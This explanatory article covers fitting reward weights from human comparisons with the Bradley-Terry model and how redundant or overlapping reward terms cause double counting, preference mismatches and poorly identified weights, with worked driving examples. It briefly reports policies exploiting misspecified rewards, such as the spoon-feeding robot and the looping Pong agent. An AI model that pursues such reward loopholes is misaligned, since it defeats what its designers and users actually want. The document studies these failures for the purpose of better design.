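# Redundant reward terms and preference mismatch: what overlapping features do to reward weights learned from human comparisons

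## What is fitted when a reward is learned from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program or robot by trial and error. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and training changes the program's behaviour to raise that number. For some tasks the number is easy to get, such as the score in a video game. For others, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People can usually still tell which of two attempts went better, and a family of methods learns the reward function from these judgements.

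The reward function in these methods is often a weighted sum of measured quantities, such as distance travelled and damage done. Engineers choose the quantities, and the weights are fitted to human comparisons. When two quantities partly measure the same thing, the comparisons may not determine how to divide the weight between them, or may lead to the wrong division. The learned function may then rank a pair of outcomes the opposite way from the people who made the comparisons. Such a pair is called a preference mismatch.

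### Terms, weights and the linear reward

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a robot or vehicle passes through in one attempt at a task, usually together with the actions it took. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, so running a policy produces trajectories. With language models, the prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as a single action, so people compare responses instead of trajectories.

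A reward term, or feature, is a measured quantity in the reward, and its weight is the number that multiplies it before the terms are added. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that attaches a leg to a chair. The terms could be the arm's distance from the chair, the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair. Engineers supply these terms in advance. The robot then has to learn from the human's feedback that the angle of the leg matters a lot and the orientation of the chair much less.

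In the notation of Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the reward of a trajectory ξ is

r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ),

where φ(ξ) lists the values of the d terms for that trajectory and w lists their weights. This is the linear reward. The word "linear" restricts only the final addition, and the terms themselves can be as curved as the engineer likes. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, work with a simulated car and four such terms: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and collision avoidance. Their speed term is minus the squared deviation from a target speed, and their collision term falls off exponentially with the squared distance to the other car. They add up each term over the time steps of a drive, so that a whole drive comes down to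 four numbers.

### From comparisons to weights

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the fit needs a rule that links rewards to the chance of each answer. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

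P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two options have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring A, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts the odds of a win.

For a linear reward, the difference r(A) − r(B) equals w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Biyik and colleagues write the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B) as ψ. It is the value of each reward term in A minus its value in B. The fit uses only ψ and the person's answer from each comparison. If two drives have the same number of collisions, including zero, comparing them gives no information about the collision weight.

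Fitting means choosing the weights under which the observed answers were most probable. Write ψᵢ for the feature difference in comparison i, always subtracting the rejected option from the chosen one. The likelihood of all the answers is then the product

L(w) = ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψᵢ)),

and the fit maximises L, or, what comes to the same thing, minimises the negative of its logarithm. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the linear version back to work by Springall in 1973. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of present-day reward models in the same terms, as logistic regression on reward differences.

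The model is a logistic regression without an intercept, the constant that sets the odds when every input is zero. Here, the inputs are all zero when the two options are alike in every measured respect, so the odds should be even. An intercept would also break the requirement that swapping A and B turns a probability p into 1 − p. A constant added to every reward cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is good.

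Doubling all the weights doesn't change any ranking, which is why Biyik and colleagues restrict w to a length of at most 1. But in the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling the weights pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently people choose. The ratios between the weights represent what people prefer. Whether comparisons can determine those ratios when terms overlap is a separate question.

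Sun and colleagues derive the logistic curve by assuming that each response has a fixed true value and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value before choosing. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives the similar Thurstone model. Neither assumption is obviously true of human raters, and Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to include a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

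### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a reward scores two drives on two terms, distance in kilometres and damage in arbitrary units. The current weights are 0.5 for distance and −2 for damage.

| | Distance | Damage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 6 | 2 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 2 = −1 |
| Drive B | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 0 |
| Difference, A − B | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The model gives A a chance of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%. If the person picks A anyway, the fit moves each weight in the direction of the slope of the log-likelihood. That slope is one minus the chance the model gave to the chosen option, here 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, times the feature difference, which gives 1.46 for distance and 0.73 for damage. A step of one tenth of the slope raises the distance weight from 0.5 to about 0.65 and the damage weight from −2 to about −1.93. The chance the model gives A then rises from 27% to 35%. If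 the person had picked B, both weights would have moved the other way, and by less, because the model already gave B a 73% chance.

The person may have chosen A only for the longer distance, perhaps without noticing the damage. Because the answer doesn't include a reason, the fit changes both weights, each in proportion to how much its term differed between the drives. A term with the same value in both drives would have kept its weight. If the fit changed a weight by the wrong amount, only other comparisons, in which distance and damage differ in other proportions, can correct it.

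The training step depends on the size of the feature difference as well as on the surprise. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that this matters in reward models for language models. Among pairs of responses for which the model was equally wrong, the steps grew with the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation. They were weakest for pairs from reasoning tasks, where a single slip can separate a right answer from a wrong one. This hardly matters in a problem with two weights, since the fit eventually arrives at the same place, but that isn't guaranteed in a large network. Rescaling each pair's contribution by its distance raised accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard test by more than 5%.

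With few comparisons, maximising the likelihood can produce extremely large weights, because if some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, doubling those weights always raises the likelihood. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights or a prior belief that they are small. The cap on the length of w is one version. Christiano and colleagues penalised the squared size of the parameters and tuned the penalty using the error on held-out comparisons.

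### From the learned reward to a policy

In a second stage, an optimiser searches for behaviour that scores highly on the fitted reward function. Katz and colleagues scored 10,000 candidate drives and kept the best one. More often the second stage is full reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives the learned reward and is updated to receive more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, has the same structure. People compare pairs of responses written by a language model, a reward model is trained on those comparisons, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model.

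The first stage only has to rank the compared pairs correctly. The second searches for the highest score it can reach, and a linear reward has no upper limit. At the weights just computed, a drive of 60 kilometres with 15 units of damage scores about 9.9, far above the 0.7 of drive B. The comparisons covered only trips of four and six kilometres with a dent or two, but the formula applies the same trade-off (roughly one unit of damage for every three kilometres) to a drive that wrecks the car.

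This gap between the situations people compared and those the trained policy produces is called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues encountered it when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, so that the reward model was also trained on the new behaviour.

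In the usual RLHF setup, people compare responses before the policy is trained, and training then moves the policy's responses away from the ones they compared. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that more comparisons of the old kind need not help. Their proof assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, which is surely realistic. Unlimited data then lead to the best approximation for the old responses, which is generally not the best one for the new responses. The standard precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the model it started from. Practitioners also call this regularisation, but it constrains the policy rather than the reward weights.

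### Where weighted sums occur

Most studies that use reinforcement learning for autonomous driving combine their reward terms in a weighted sum, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre are among the most frequent terms in work with the driving simulator CARLA. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a sum of nine reward terms for one of its driving policies, including separate terms for alignment with the lane and position within it.

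Papers on legged robots have similar tables. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) computes the total reward for a four-legged robot with an arm as r = Σ wᵢrᵢ. *SSR* (2026) rewards a humanoid for matching a commanded velocity and keeping its body at the right height. It also penalizes abrupt joint commands with two terms, one for the change between successive commands (weight −0.12) and one for the change in that change (−0.06).

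Engineers set the coefficients in these robot and driving tables without using human comparisons. The tables show how common this form of reward is and how easily related terms end up in it together, but they are not evidence of what weights those terms would get if fitted to human comparisons.

For language models, a multi-attribute reward model scores a response on several named qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and a weighted sum can combine the scores when a single number is needed. A rubric is a weighted checklist for scoring a response, and each item, called a criterion, acts as a reward term.

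### Reward models without named terms

Many reward models today are neural networks that take in the raw state or text without being given a list of terms. They still use the linear form internally. Xie and colleagues describe the standard design for language models, in which the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers and a final layer takes their weighted sum. These numbers are features the network learns itself, and they are unlabeled.

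Katz and colleagues combined their four hand-written driving terms with one term that a small network learned from each driver's answers. The combined reward predicted choices better than the four terms alone for 14 of their 15 participants. Plots of the learned term showed that it responded to heading and to how near the other car was, which the hand-written terms already covered. For some drivers, the learned term favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading term cancelled the effect. The sum of the terms produced sensible driving, but neither weight on its own reliably indicated what the driver wanted.

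A network without any named terms can rely on a correlated property in the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained one on computer-generated comparisons of a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Almost all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth shrinks along with the true distance. The network learned to give more reward as the signed difference fell, and it ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the learned reward kept rising, and the policy trained on it carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

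## When is a reward term redundant, and what does double counting do?

In the spoon-feeding task, the signed difference and the true distance diverged once the spoon passed the mouth. Some overlapping terms can never diverge like this, because they measure the same thing under two names. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) call two or more terms redundant when they include measurements of the same outcome. By that definition, terms can be correlated without being redundant and, less obviously, redundant without being correlated.

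### Four kinds of overlap

The simplest overlap is an exact duplicate, such as distance in kilometres beside distance in miles. Any pair of weights on these two terms amounts to a single weight on distance, and no policy can change one term without changing the other. Duplicates can be hard to spot when they look like different quantities, as speed and distance do. One driving reward that Knox and colleagues examined adds the car's speed in metres per second to the total ten times a second, for speeds up to 5 metres per second. Over a whole drive, this adds up to ten times the distance in metres. If the designers had also included a term for metres travelled, they would have rewarded the same metres twice.

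Two reward terms can also overlap only partly. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car. Both penalise crash damage to the car. The collision penalty can also cover harm to people and other objects, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. A policy can reduce wear without affecting the collision penalty, but any change in crash damage to the car changes both terms.

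Sometimes one term measures a means and another measures its end. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, give an example from multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for choosing among options by scoring each one on weighted objectives. A plan for a lake might have one objective for the phosphorus that enters the water and another for eutrophication, the heavy growth of algae that phosphorus feeds. If people care about phosphorus only because of the algae, any weight on phosphorus is extra weight on the algae. The two terms tend to change together because one affects the other, but the link is loose, since a lake can receive less phosphorus and still fill with algae for other reasons.

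Finally, two terms can measure different outcomes that are correlated in the data. Marttunen and colleagues mention sewers, where poor pipe repairs lead to both contaminated groundwater and pipe failures. People have reason to care about both, so neither term is redundant. A policy can change one outcome entirely independently of the other only in cases like this, where the terms share no outcome and neither outcome causes the other. For example, a city could protect its groundwater without repairing the pipes, and the pipes would still fail.

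Researchers also use the word "overlap" for terms that conflict. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe progress as overlapping with safety, because risk rises as soon as a vehicle leaves a standstill. A parked car covers no distance and has no crashes, so the two rise together. They are still separate outcomes, because a better driver covers more kilometres with fewer crashes. Deleting either term would remove something people want the reward to measure.

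Correlation alone isn't enough to identify which kind of overlap is present. Marttunen and colleagues list three possible explanations for a strong positive correlation between objectives: the objectives overlap, one is a means to the other, or both have a common cause. Decision analysts can often tolerate this ambiguity, because if the options that do well on one objective also do well on another, dividing the weight differently between the two hardly affects the ranking. One of their cases, a wastewater plan near Zürich, compared 13 options, so a correlation across those 13 covered every option under consideration. A policy isn't limited to a fixed list of options, and distribution shift can break the correlation.

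### Two crashes

Knox and colleagues name two harms from redundant terms. The overlap can encourage one part of what people want too strongly, and it makes the combined effect of the terms harder for the designer to understand. A small version of their collision example illustrates the first harm.

Suppose people care about three costs of a drive, measured in thousands of dollars: repairs to the car, harm to others, and wear. They weigh every dollar equally, so the true cost is the sum of the three. The designer, however, builds the reward from two penalties, each with a weight of 1. Term D is repair cost plus harm to others, and term R is repair cost plus wear.

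| | Repair | Harm to others | Wear | True cost | D | R | D + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash A | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Crash B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 17 |

People prefer crash B, which costs $1,000 less in total. The reward function counts B's larger repair bill twice, so it ranks crash A ahead by $4,000, which is a preference mismatch. A policy trained on this reward would choose crash A, causing $6,000 more harm to other people to save $5,000 on its own repairs.

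Double counting adds the difference in repair cost a second time, on top of the true difference in cost. B's true cost is 1 lower than A's, but its repair cost is 5 higher, so double counting makes B look 4 costlier than A (−1 + 5 = 4) and reverses their order. If the worse crash had also had the higher repair cost, double counting would have widened the gap without changing the order. A designer who tests the reward only on crashes where every kind of damage gets worse together will therefore find nothing wrong.

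Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. With weights w_D and w_R, the total penalty is

(w_D + w_R) × repair + w_D × harm + w_R × wear.

The weight on repairs is always the sum of the other two. People want all three to be equal, which is impossible for any positive values of w_D and w_R. Cutting the weight on R to less than a fifth of the weight on D would put these two crashes in the right order, but wear would then count for less than a fifth of what it should. The same constraint applies to weights fitted to comparisons, although fitting can shift them to offset some of the double counting.

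From crash A to crash B, D falls by 1 while R rises by 5, even though both include the repair cost, because harm to others moves in the opposite direction and hides the overlap. A designer who looked for redundancy only among terms that rise and fall together would miss this pair.

Changing the terms does work. Knox and colleagues recommend either moving the shared part into its own term or removing it from all but one term. In their example, the designer splits the collision penalty into harm to humans and animals, harm to external objects, and added repair costs, then drops the added repair costs because the repair-cost penalty already includes them. In the two-crash example, D then covers only harm to others, and the totals are 10 for A and 9 for B, which are the true costs.

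Knox and colleagues add that the separation isn't always straightforward. If a simulator returns collision damage as a single number, the designer may have no way to split it. Overlap can also be hard to spot from the terms' names. A term for obeying the law might include the harm that offences do to other people, and a collision term may already cover some of that harm.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

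A check for redundancy is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for reward functions. A designer can apply most of them without training anything. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, but failing any of the last four, which include the redundancy check, is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for ways of behaving as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
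| 2. Mismatched preference orderings | People agree that one trajectory is better, and the reward function ranks the other one higher |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | The reward function favours gambles that people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way that earns reward |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two or more terms include measurements of the same outcome |
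| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tune the reward function until the trained agent performs well |
| 8. Incomplete problem specification | A publication leaves out the reward function, the time step or the conditions that end an attempt, for example |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail. Only one of the ten had described its problem thoroughly in print, so they usually got help from the original researchers.

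For the second check, they compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trajectory with the crash a higher score.

The reward function published with the CARLA simulator is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, and 2 each for driving fully onto the sidewalk or into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the crash, so it finishes with 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

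The two reward functions that passed this check failed the next one, on risk. One of them came from work on crossing intersections, where a successful trip scores 0.8, a crash scores −10.1 and staying put scores −1. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. The reward function therefore favours driving even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. The other was stricter, but it still favoured driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

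Knox and colleagues don't claim that redundant terms caused the seven failures, and their calculations give little reason to think they did. One of the seven reward functions penalises standing still twice, once for missing the desired speed and once for covering too little distance. The parked car scores about −3,711 and the crash about 175. Removing the distance term would raise the parked car's score by 360, far too little to rank it above the crash. Another reward function has a bonus for overtaking as well as a reward for speed, but on the way to the crash, overtaking earns about 4 points and speed earns 675.

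In the CARLA reward function, the overlap favours safety, because a crash that throws the car into the other lane incurs two penalties, and removing one would slightly raise the crash's score. The failures seem to come mainly from the relative size of the terms. Rewards for progress build up at every time step or every metre, and a single collision penalty is too small to cancel them.

The paper is also limited evidence about redundancy in general. Knox and colleagues illustrate redundant attributes with an invented reward function, and they don't count how many of the 19 publications had any. The publications date from 2017 to 2020, and one of the seven failing reward functions was for a racing video game, which they say shouldn't be held to real-world safety standards. Most importantly for learned rewards, people had set the weights by hand. All eight research teams that described their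 design process started with a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably, so the seven-in-nine figure doesn't estimate how often weights fitted to human comparisons go wrong.

Trial and error illustrates the second harm from redundancy. A designer who sees too much wear in the two-crash example would raise the weight on R. That also increases the penalty for crash damage relative to the penalty for harm to others, and the designer may not notice until the car has to choose between two crashes.

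Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could also serve as a partial test of learned reward functions. Fitting the weights doesn't change the terms, so any redundancy among them remains.

### Non-redundancy in decision analysis

Decision analysts have long had a rule against double counting. Marttunen and colleagues list properties that a good set of objectives should have, drawing on several textbooks, including Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's. One property is non-redundancy, meaning "no double counting or partially overlapping objectives". Another is completeness, meaning that the objectives cover every important consequence of the options.

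Completeness and non-redundancy conflict, because an objective added to fill a gap can easily overlap with an existing one. Large public decisions tend to collect too many objectives, because specialists describe their own fields in detail and interested parties add objectives that favour the option they want. When Marttunen and colleagues ask experts how important an objective is, they try to limit double counting by telling them in the questionnaire to leave out any value that belongs to another objective on the list.

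Even when attributes don't overlap, how a list divides them can affect their weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, which are diagrams that divide general objectives into more specific attributes. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the number of attributes specifying them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

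This splitting effect differs from the double count in the two-crash example, where adding the terms gives repairs too much influence even if the designer chose each weight with care. In the splitting experiment, nothing appears twice, and the extra influence comes from the people who assign the weights. Both effects can occur when a list contains two overlapping terms, because people may give the pair too much weight in total, and the sum then counts the shared part twice.

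Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, conjecture that people first divide the weight equally among the attributes in front of them, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. Suppose three objectives deserve a third of the weight each, and someone splits the first into two attributes. Dividing the weight equally among the four attributes gives the split objective half the total. If people adjust only halfway back to a third, it ends up with about 42%. Jacobi and Hobbs use a model of this process to estimate the bias and correct the weights for it.

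Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) question this effect in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objecting that averages over large groups don't describe what individuals do. Averages also drift towards even weights, which by itself favours whichever objective has more attributes. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. It suggests this happens because people's answers mostly reflect the order of importance of the attributes, and only partly how much more important one is than another. Rescaling the weights to a fixed total then distorts them further.

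Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the earlier experiments. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, and its findings on how a hierarchy's structure affects weights mostly agreed with previous research. Taken together, the evidence suggests that splitting an objective often raises its total weight across a group, but not for every person or every method of asking.

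Learning rewards from comparisons may reduce the splitting effect without removing it. A person who compares two drives judges each as a whole and doesn't assign weights to separate terms. Weber and colleagues found that the effect still appeared when weights were derived from such holistic judgments, though it was somewhat weaker than when people were asked about attributes separately. The effect applies more directly to rubrics, since someone has to assign a weight to each criterion and may list the same quality several times.

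### When overlap is deliberate

Designers sometimes have good reasons to include overlapping terms. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend that a driving reward include both a penalty for collisions and a continuous penalty for risky driving. The risk penalty might apply when time-to-collision, an estimate of the seconds left before the car hits something, falls below a threshold. In some versions, the penalty grows as that time shrinks. They argue that with a collision penalty alone, a drive full of near misses scores as well as a careful one. The risk penalty lets the policy learn from a close call before it has an accident.

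A crash that follows a close approach incurs both penalties. Whether this is double counting depends on why people dislike the close approach. Knox and colleagues point out that late braking can frighten passengers even when the car was never in danger. To the extent that the risk term represents this fear, it measures an outcome that the collision term doesn't. Otherwise, the risk term only guides the policy away from collisions. Knox and colleagues would class that as reward shaping, which means adding rewards for useful behaviour to the true reward to speed up learning.

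Shaping is the most common form of deliberate overlap in their survey, appearing in 13 of the 19 publications. Examples include rewards for staying in the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These terms encourage behaviour that is usually good driving, but they can backfire. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One of the 13 publications, on the racing game, acknowledged that its cars took poor lines around the track because the reward function kept them in the middle.

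Terms for real outcomes can also conflict, but Knox and colleagues distinguish these conflicts from those that shaping terms cause. If fuel cost and collisions both matter and have the right weights, using more fuel to avoid a crash makes the drive better overall. A policy that gives up safety to stay in the centre of the lane benefits no one. This is why, among the eight checks, unsafe shaping counts as a fault and redundancy only as a warning.

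Shaping is defensible under certain conditions. Knox and colleagues ask designers to write the true reward separately and report scores on it, so that anyone can see how much the extra terms reduce it. They also ask designers to prefer methods that guarantee policy invariance, which means that the extra terms don't change which policies are best. None of the eight publications with shaping that they studied in detail described this separation or discussed such a guarantee. Shaping can also be temporary. For example, a designer could start with a small collision penalty, so that the car doesn't learn to stay parked, and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

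Imperfect measurements are another reason to accept some overlap. No sensor can measure passenger experience directly. Knox and colleagues consider measuring it with satisfaction surveys, which suffer from biased self-reports, or by whether the passenger chooses the same service again, which surely depends on price as well. A designer could reasonably use both, since their errors have different sources. The overlap does no harm as long as the two weights together reflect what passenger experience is worth, but giving each measure the full weight would count that experience twice.

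Marttunen and colleagues see a case for sometimes keeping a technically irrelevant objective in public decisions, so that people can see the analysis considered their concern. Merging objectives also has drawbacks, because a merged objective may be too broad to measure or weigh sensibly, and people may give it less weight than they gave its parts. The designer of a reward function has an easier compromise, which is to record the extra quantity for every drive but leave it out of the sum.

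## Can comparisons separate the weights of overlapping terms?

When a designer keeps two overlapping terms in the sum, the fit has to divide the weight between them. It can do this only with pairs of options in which one term changes without a matching change in the other. If the comparisons include no such pairs, they cannot determine the division, however many comparisons there are. If they include only a few, the fit can estimate the total weight accurately but divide it so badly that one term gets the wrong sign.

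### Exact redundancy

Suppose the duplicate terms from earlier, distance in kilometres and distance in miles, have weights of 0.5 and 0. The reward of every drive stays the same if all the weight moves to miles (0 and 0.805) or if only half of it does (0.25 and 0.40).

The same thing happens whenever some combination of terms never differs between the compared options. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the products w·ψᵢ, where ψᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i. Let v be a list of numbers, not all zero, with v·ψᵢ = 0 for every comparison. Then, for any number c,

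(w + cv)·ψᵢ = w·ψᵢ + c(v·ψᵢ) = w·ψᵢ,

so L(w + cv) = L(w). For kilometres and miles, v is (1, −1.609), because a difference in kilometres minus 1.609 times the same difference in miles is always zero. An optimiser will still return a pair of weights, but which pair depends on where it started. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the answer unique, but the division then comes from the penalty and not from the comparisons.

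To state the condition for any number of terms, put the feature differences in a matrix Ψ, with one row per comparison and one column per term. The weights are identifiable exactly when

rank(Ψ) = d,

where d is the number of terms. The rank is the number of columns that remain after removing every column that is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, the matrix Σ = ΨᵀΨ/N, where N is the number of comparisons, must be invertible. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, gives the same condition for the weights in a person's reward. The logistic function always increases, so two sets of weights give the same choice probabilities only if they give the same reward difference in every comparison. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, only one set of weights can do that.

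Pairwise correlations aren't enough to test this condition. Suppose a reward has terms for repair cost, harm to others, and the total of the two. If repair cost and harm are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the total. But the total minus the other two terms is always zero, so the rank is 2 instead of 3.

The condition also depends on which options people compare. In the first worked example, the drives differed by 2 km and 1 unit of damage, for a reward difference of −1. Weights of −1 for distance and 1 for damage give the same difference, although they reward damage and penalise distance. If every pair of drives differed in this 2-to-1 ratio, no number of answers could rule out the second set of weights. Pairs with other ratios would rule it out, but no such pairs exist for kilometres and miles, because the ratio between them is fixed.

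More detailed answers don't help with exact redundancy either. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signals such as response time to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. But in a linear reward, preference strength is also w·ψ, so adding a multiple of v to the weights leaves it unchanged too.

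### Scores for items and weights for attributes

Statisticians also use the Bradley-Terry model to rank items such as sports teams, giving each item its own score. A constant added to every score cancels out here too, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The comparisons also have to connect all the items, because if two leagues never play each other, their results can't show which is stronger.

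When items share attributes, comparisons can sometimes determine the attributes' weights even if they don't connect all the items. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four options and two yes-or-no attributes. A person compares an option that has neither attribute with one that has both, then an option that has only the first with one that has only the second. No comparison links the two pairs, but answers to the first comparison determine the sum of the two weights and answers to the second determine their difference, which together give both weights.

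Li and Xu prove a general version of the rank condition. The options are divided into groups so that comparisons connect all the options within each group but never cross between groups. The weights are identifiable exactly when no change in them would shift the rewards of all options within each group by the same amount. They also show that when this condition fails, removing the undetermined directions still yields a unique set of weights that gives the same choice probability for every pair people compared.

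A model can also combine a score for each item with weights for other variables, called covariates. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, makes the chance that i beats j a logistic function of

βᵢ − βⱼ + z·γ,

where β is an item's score, z lists the covariates for that comparison, and γ lists their weights. With n + 1 items, one score fixed at zero and p covariates, the model is identifiable if the matrix that combines the columns for scores and covariates has rank n + p. Home advantage can satisfy this, because a team keeps the same score when it plays away. But if each covariate is just the difference between fixed attributes of the two items, the condition fails. Any effect of a team's average height, for example, could equally well be part of the team's score.

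Li and Xu describe a way around this from earlier work on ranking. It requires the item scores to add up to zero and to have no linear relationship with the attributes. If the comparisons connect all the items, the attribute weights are unique. But the requirement is a convention that assigns everything the scores and attributes share to the attributes, and the comparisons would fit just as well if some of it were assigned to the scores. A reward that adds a flexible learned term to hand-written ones can have a similar problem. In the driving experiment by Katz and colleagues, a large weight on the heading term cancelled part of the learned term.

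### Near-redundancy

Terms that overlap only partly usually pass the rank test, because a single unusual comparison is enough to make Ψ full rank. How precisely the comparisons determine the weights is a separate question. The answer depends on the information matrix,

I(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing the first option in comparison i, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. With enough comparisons, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted weights. A comparison tells the fit most when the person could go either way, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and only about 0.05 when one option has a 95% chance.

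Suppose a reward for driving has two yes-or-no terms, one for staying in lane and one for staying off the kerb, and people compare 400 pairs of drives. In 390 pairs, one drive does both and the other does neither. In the remaining 10, one drive stays in lane but hits the kerb, and the other leaves its lane but avoids the kerb. Each term differs by 1 or −1 between the drives in a pair, and the correlation between the two terms' differences is (390 − 10)/400 = 0.95.

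The reward difference is the sum of the two weights in the 390 pairs and the difference between the weights in the other 10. The sum is therefore estimated from 390 answers, but only 10 show how that sum is split between the weights. If all the answers are about equally uncertain, the variance of the fitted difference between the weights is 39 times that of their fitted sum.

The general formulas for two standardised terms, whose differences each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ, are

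- variance of each weight: 1/(1 − ρ²)
- variance of the sum: 2/(1 + ρ)
- variance of the difference: 2/(1 − ρ).

The unit is the variance each weight would have with the same number of comparisons but uncorrelated terms. Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of each weight | Standard error of each weight | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
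|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 1.03 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 1.01 | 200 |

When two terms overlap heavily, comparisons barely constrain how the total weight is divided between them. At a correlation of 0.95, each weight's standard error is 3.2 times as large as it would be without the overlap. The estimate of their sum, however, is more precise than it would be if the terms were uncorrelated, because nearly every comparison gives direct information about the sum.

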